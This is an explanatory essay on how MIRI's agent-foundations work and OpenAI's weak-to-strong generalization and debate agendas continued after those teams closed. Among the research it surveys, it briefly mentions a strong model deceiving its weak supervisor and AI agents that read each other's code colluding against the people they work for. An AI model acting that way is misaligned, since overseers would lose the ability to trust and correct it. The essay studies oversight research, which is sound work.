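Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, published in 2025, seems to have attracted more interest than anything else the former team has done since the closure. *Condensation* (2025), Demski's review of the theory, contrasts it with ordinary information theory, which deals with how to store information when you have to encode everything. Eisenstat considers how to store information so that someone can answer typical questions by looking up only a small part of it.

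A doctor's surgery could compress all its records into one small file, but staff would have to unpack the whole file to find one address. If the surgery instead kept one card for each household and one for each patient, staff could answer most questions with only two cards. The household card holds information that several patients share, so it works rather like a concept. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), which came out of conversations between Demski and Eisenstat, compares packets of information like these cards to droplets.

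According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory's main claim is that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on what the concepts are. If this holds for real AI systems, people might be able to find a concept such as consent inside one, and find it again after the system has rewritten itself. Demski now places most of his hope for defining agency and alignment in this theory.

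Eisenstat also has money to continue. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant for his programme that would fund one theorist at $80,000 a year for more than seven years.

Scott Garrabrant, the only member MIRI's newsletter named, is harder to classify. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists a paper by Garrabrant and others on factored space models. According to *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, these models reproduce the independence relations found in standard causal diagrams and also order the variables in a way that can serve as a notion of time. But the survey's coverage starts at the end of November 2024, only five months after the closure, so Garrabrant may have done much of this research at MIRI, and the paper isn't enough to show that he continued after the team closed.

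At least two members of the team therefore continued the work. The newsletter referred to the rest only as "others", so it doesn't show what share of the team continued.

### Stayers and newcomers outside MIRI

Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant were MIRI employees, so they count neither as people who stayed nor as newcomers. Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest example of someone who stayed. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks a mathematical theory that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that the agenda had the equivalent of three people working on it full-time, with money from four funders. As MIRI turned away from mathematics, a project supporting Kosoy's agenda hired two researchers, Alex Appel and Gergely Szücs, according to the project's sister organisation, ALTER Israel (2024).

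Kosoy's recent work starts from a weakness in the usual theory of learning. A learner normally does well if one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. That is unlikely when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study learners whose hypotheses describe the world only in part, and let an adversary choose the rest. They measure the learner's loss, called regret, over T rounds:

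*regret = T × V − expected total reward*

V is the reward per round that the best choice would guarantee, whatever the adversary did, to someone who knew the true hypothesis.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one special case, with regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, it would lose 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the loss per round would keep shrinking. But several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which probably means no efficient algorithm exists for them. Kosoy and Pathak describe the paper as a small step towards learners that could help with alignment. Arb did not name Pathak on the agenda in 2025, so Pathak may be a newcomer.

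John Wentworth has also continued his earlier work on natural abstractions. Gretta Duleba, who was MIRI's communications manager when it closed the team, is new to the research and now works with him full time. Natural abstractions and condensation have similar goals and methods, and *A summary of Condensation and its relation to natural latents* compares the two. These researchers read and review each other's work, so the similarity is less encouraging than it would be if separate groups had reached their theories independently.

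Alex Altair, who runs the small group Dovetail, probably counts as someone who stayed in agent foundations, since the group was already active in 2024. People who first worked on the subject through Dovetail's fellowship are newcomers.

Ideas from MIRI's early research also have new users, who haven't necessarily joined MIRI's agenda. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) both build on reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers helped develop in 2015. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. They let agents reason about each other without an endless regress.

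Funding may have become harder to find as MIRI closed its team. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave $25,000 to that research organisation noted that the large AI safety funders were tending to move away from agent foundations and interpretability. Even so, three or four grants can keep most of this research going. Arb's 2025 entry on tiling lists only four outputs, two of them by Demski.

### Are the results any good?

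MIRI's leaders doubted that results would come fast enough, and the work published since 2024 gives them little reason to change their minds. The researchers make modest claims for it, and no company seems to have changed how it builds AI because of it. The MATS page *Abram Demski* still describes useful advice for AI engineers as something the research would produce if it went well.

Defenders reply that someone has to do the conceptual work first. Demski thinks confusion about concepts such as human values is what holds AI safety back. Levine gives the example of a company that wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit", so it measures time spent on the platform. The system can score well by making people angry or addicted. Better definitions might prevent such mistakes, although people hardly needed a theory of agents to discover this one.

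Researchers can at least check whether their theorems are correct. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues described DIMCID, a program that plays a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. It reads its opponent's code and defects if it can prove that its cooperating would mean the opponent defects. They stated that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that this is wrong.

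The proof uses Löb's theorem again. DIMCID looks for a proof that at least one of the two players defects. If it finds one, it defects, so the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Given enough room to search, DIMCID finds the proof and defects against every opponent, even one that would never defect. The result matters because AI agents that can read each other's code might cooperate in useful ways or, as Levine warns, collude against the people they work for.

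Such corrections show that the field can find its mistakes, but they don't show that its theorems apply to AI systems trained on data. More convincing progress would include:

- A tiling theorem for agents that learn, are uncertain and have limited computing power, with conditions that an engineer could check.
- A practical limit on how long the proofs behind these games must be. Levine lists this as an open problem, and suggests starting by programming two simple agents and finding the shortest proof search at which they cooperate.
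- A test of condensation on real networks. If two networks trained separately on the same data organised it well by the theory's standard but did not share the predicted concepts, that would count against using it for alignment.

AI could speed up the first two, since it already helps with mathematical proof and discovery. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter wanted the agenda kept alive so that it would be ready for a period of AI-assisted research. This possible speedup weakens MIRI's argument about time, but the same progress in AI also shortens the time available. Faster proofs would help less if the hard part is choosing the right definitions.

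### What their persistence shows

Agent foundations research costs little to continue, and its problems are absorbing enough to attract people whether or not the agenda has merit. *Elementary Condensation* reports that its author was "nerd-sniped", or hooked by an irresistible problem, by a paper with forty pages of mathematics. Most of these researchers would probably have stayed whether MIRI left because of the evidence or because of its new priorities, so we can learn almost nothing about MIRI's reason from their staying. MIRI's own explanation is much more informative.

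The former employees' choices are slightly stronger evidence. They knew the work as well as anyone, and at least two of them continued it after MIRI had given up on it. But they may agree with MIRI's leaders that the agenda will probably fail, and continue because, after years of specialised training, they see nothing more useful to do.

Their findings since then are better evidence about the agenda itself. Eisenstat's theory of condensation shows that there were still new ideas to discover in 2024, which MIRI had not denied. MIRI's leaders doubted that significant results would come in time, and by the end of 2026 nobody had produced one that clearly proved them wrong. Condensation is the best candidate, and a successful test on trained networks would be a much stronger argument for the agenda than ten more people joining it.

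## Weak-to-strong generalization and debate after OpenAI's team dissolved

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and published no result that counted against the team's research. The team studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One of its agendas, weak-to-strong generalization, had been public for only five months. University researchers have since written far more about it than OpenAI did, some of them with OpenAI's money. Work on debate, an older agenda that also began at OpenAI, continued instead at new employers.

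### How a weak model can train a stronger one

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, perhaps nobody will be able to tell whether the code is safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied a version of this problem that researchers can test today in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

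1. They trained the weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained the strong model on the weak model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find the best score it could reach.

Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

*PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best score − weak model's score)*

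If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a strong model has already learned a great deal from its general training on text, so the weak labels may only need to indicate which task people want it to do.

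On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. Recovery was lower on chess puzzles, and almost zero when the weakest models supplied the labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their models, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10%. No method worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues called theirs proofs of concept.

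They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. GPT-4's training data included plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman system's training data may include no superhuman work. Such a system would also probably be good at predicting human mistakes, so it might imitate its supervisors more easily than GPT-4 did.

Outsiders could easily continue this research because it works with any pair of models, large or small, and OpenAI published the code. But the data on chatbot answers was private, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment that produced the most worrying result.

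### Why the team ended

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Leike posted that he had resigned on Tuesday 14 May, just after Sutskever announced his departure, according to Fortune (2024). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Leike gave his reasons that Friday. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. When OpenAI launched the team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that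 it never got close to that much, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out their own approach to safety. As Kahn reads it, they wanted much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe.

Neither side mentioned a failed experiment. The decision to drop the work therefore looks mostly opportunity-driven, although the evidence comes largely from people who had fallen out with the company or would speak only anonymously. The disappointing result on chatbot answers might also have made managers less willing to give the team resources. But Burns and colleagues had called their findings "highly encouraging" five months earlier, and nothing published since suggests that the team had changed its mind.

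It is hard to say when OpenAI dropped this work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman soon returned. One said the shortage began earlier. But OpenAI had not yet published its weak-to-strong paper in November 2023, so a list of outsiders working on the idea before then would be almost empty. The cutoff therefore has to be May 2024, when the team dissolved, although OpenAI's support may already have been fading.

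Some related work continued inside OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) cites a Wired report that other research groups would absorb the team's work and that co-founder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman left within three months. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) also names Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among those who had left by August. At least six of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors had then gone, including Sutskever, Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over a leak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some of the team's remaining members could work on similar projects elsewhere in the company.

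*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper from the summer of 2024 about models that find mistakes in code, may be one such project. In it, the researchers thank Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". However, they probably did much of the work before May, and it concerns how to help supervisors, whereas weak-to-strong generalization concerns how to learn from supervisors who stay weak. In 2025, Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. By then Leike was leading Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team.

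### The grants to outsiders

While the team still existed, OpenAI had started paying outsiders to work on the same problems. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the topics. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could get $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get $150,000 for one year, half for living costs and half for computing and research. The larger grants were to last one to two years, and applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to UTS's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice for staff at an Australian university.

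OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks, so most of the projects probably began in the spring of 2024, shortly before the team dissolved, and ended between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of grant recipients, but two are known. UVA Engineering mentions a grant-supported project by Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who works on training methods for safe superintelligent systems. The other grant helped pay for a theory of why weak-to-strong generalization happens, which Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) posted as *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in the month the team dissolved.

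Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude teacher that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by learning the same two rules, but then it has no basis for classifying any other document. A student that starts from a pretrained language model is more accurate than the rules on the documents they cover, and reasonably accurate on the rest.

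The explanation depends on neighbours, which are similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose the teacher wrongly labels one document positive because it contains the phrase "incredible waste of time", but correctly labels many similar documents negative. A student that treats similar documents alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. That would raise its training error, so it learns to label the document negative. Lang and colleagues proved limits on the student's error when mistakes have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and showed that researchers can check this condition on a finite sample of data.

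Other researchers soon extended the theory to study which data helps most. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) concludes that the most helpful examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can recognise, and a hard one, which only the strong model can learn.

### Why this money matters for the comparison

The control-group argument requires outsiders who do not face the lab's incentives. OpenAI moved its own employees to other work, but grant recipients had an incentive to continue, because they had promised to spend a year or two on the agenda and had the money to do it. Their persistence over that period is a very poor guide to how they judged the evidence.

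Suppose a lab drops an agenda that ten outsiders are working on, six of whom have just begun two-year grants from the lab. A year later, all six grant recipients and two of the other four are still working on it. The recipients would probably have stayed whatever they thought of the agenda, so the 50% persistence rate among the other four is more informative than the overall rate of 80%, though it is based on only four people.

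OpenAI also influenced which researchers could be counted, because it sought grant applicants who had never worked on alignment and required no experience. Some recipients would presumably have been doing something else without the grant, which biases the count upward while the funding lasts. The bias reverses when the money runs out, since the team that wanted their work no longer exists to renew the grants.

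OpenAI ran the Fast Grants programme, which matters more than who funded it. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

Lang and colleagues might well have written much the same paper without OpenAI. They posted it no more than a few months after they could have received its grant, so they had probably begun the work earlier. Their theory also applies to labels from simple handwritten rules, which researchers had studied for years before OpenAI took an interest in weak teachers.

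### Who has continued

In its survey of 2025, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people worked full time on weak-to-strong generalization, and listed four outputs. Both figures are probably too low. The survey also lists papers with the term in their titles under another heading, and its keyword search may have missed theorists who don't mention alignment.

Reference lists give a better idea of how much research there is. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least 16 other papers with "weak-to-strong" in their titles, on subjects from images to misleading patterns in the training data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a study of how to choose a weak supervisor, cites at least four theoretical papers from ICML and NeurIPS 2025 alone, as many papers as Arb's whole entry lists.

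Few of these researchers can be stayers in the strict sense, because few people had worked on the agenda by May 2024. Chirag Pabbaraju is probably one, having co-written a paper that month on how much a student model gains over its teacher and another on the same question for ICML in 2025. Sanjeev Arora and Nathan Srebro, established theorists who co-wrote one of the other 2025 papers, look more like newcomers.

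Some of the work clearly did not depend on OpenAI. Chinese state science grants funded *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which appeared a month after the team dissolved and warned that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor. The papers from autumn 2026 came out after the longest OpenAI grants should have ended, though some may report work that began earlier.

Researchers have made progress on both methods and theory. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model learns to predict whether it can already answer a question correctly, and training skips weak labels that might do harm. On three of OpenAI's language benchmarks, this method beat those that always use the weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which weak labels bring out a skill that the strong model learned in pretraining, without erasing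 its other skills. Burns and colleagues had hoped that something close to this was happening.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) goes further by giving exact conditions for the student to outperform its teacher, but for a much simpler kind of network, in which only the last layer is trained. In some cases the student outperforms the teacher if and only if certain complex parts of the target are negligible compared with the teacher's error.

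These results help explain the phenomenon, but they do little to resolve the doubts that Burns and colleagues raised about superhuman systems. A theorem about a simplified network can't establish whether a real one would learn what its supervisors meant or what they would have said. The question of why a student would outperform its teacher is also interesting whether or not the answer makes AI safer. Many of the theorists may share the agenda's method but not OpenAI's reason for pursuing it, so the subject's growth is weak evidence that they think it will help with alignment.

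OpenAI's own interests seem to have changed. Its priority areas for a new fellowship for outside researchers include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026).

### Debate and its new employers

A supervisor who can't check an answer alone might be able to do so with help from a second AI system. In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Researchers hope that if one model gives a wrong answer, its opponent will point out the flaw, and the judge will find it easier to assess that objection than to check the whole answer. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2018. Irving later continued the research at Google DeepMind and then at the UK's AISI.

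The early experiments mostly used questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped, but perhaps only because the debaters quoted the right passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zac Kenton of Google DeepMind and others, reports experiments on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with judges that were weaker than the debaters or equally strong. Debate's advantage was smaller in these experiments.

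Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model defend its answer without a critic. The score in the table averages how well the judge identified correct answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

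| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

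Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate failed in the two pairings whose critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judges in those pairings also checked less themselves after a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as evidence rather than a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

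Rebuttals also made no measurable difference in these experiments. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit with fewer resources, so the back-and-forth of debate may be unnecessary, at least after training. But a computer could check every answer in the experiments, and debate would be most useful where that is impossible.

Theorists are working on other weaknesses. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Irving published a new version of debate meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument too complicated for the judge to follow. The same year, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. Elasky and colleagues point out that this argument depends on debate giving a reliable training signal and on several other assumptions.

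Research on debate has continued since it left OpenAI, but this is poor evidence of how researchers behave without support. Irving worked for OpenAI when he helped invent debate, and his later employers could pay for staff and computing. OpenAI also helps fund AISI's Alignment Project, though it states that its contribution has no influence on which projects AISI selects. Elasky and colleagues are closer to researchers without support, since two of them work at Palaestra Research, a small group, and the third is independent. But they started from methods and results that better-funded teams had kept producing.

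### Comparing the two agendas

OpenAI probably had no good scientific reason to stop working on weak-to-strong generalization, but the number of researchers still pursuing it and debate in 2025 does not show this. Grants from the lab would have kept some people working even after a damning result, and theorists had an interesting puzzle to work on. Leike's account and the refused requests for computing power are much better evidence of why the team ended.

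The case may be more useful for calibrating the method. To interpret what happens the next time a lab drops an agenda, an observer needs to know how many outside researchers stay when a lab leaves for reasons other than evidence, and such cases are rarely as well documented as this one. Someone could list everyone who had posted a weak-to-strong paper by the end of May 2024, separate the grant recipients, and see who began new work after the spring of 2026. The list might contain only a few dozen names, many of them co-authors, so the resulting figure would be rough at best.

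Google DeepMind and AISI, which had their own experts and other uses for the money, both chose to support debate research. Their decisions are better evidence of its promise than the number of people who stayed or a hobbyist's persistence would be. Irving moved from Google DeepMind to AISI, however, so the two decisions were not fully independent.
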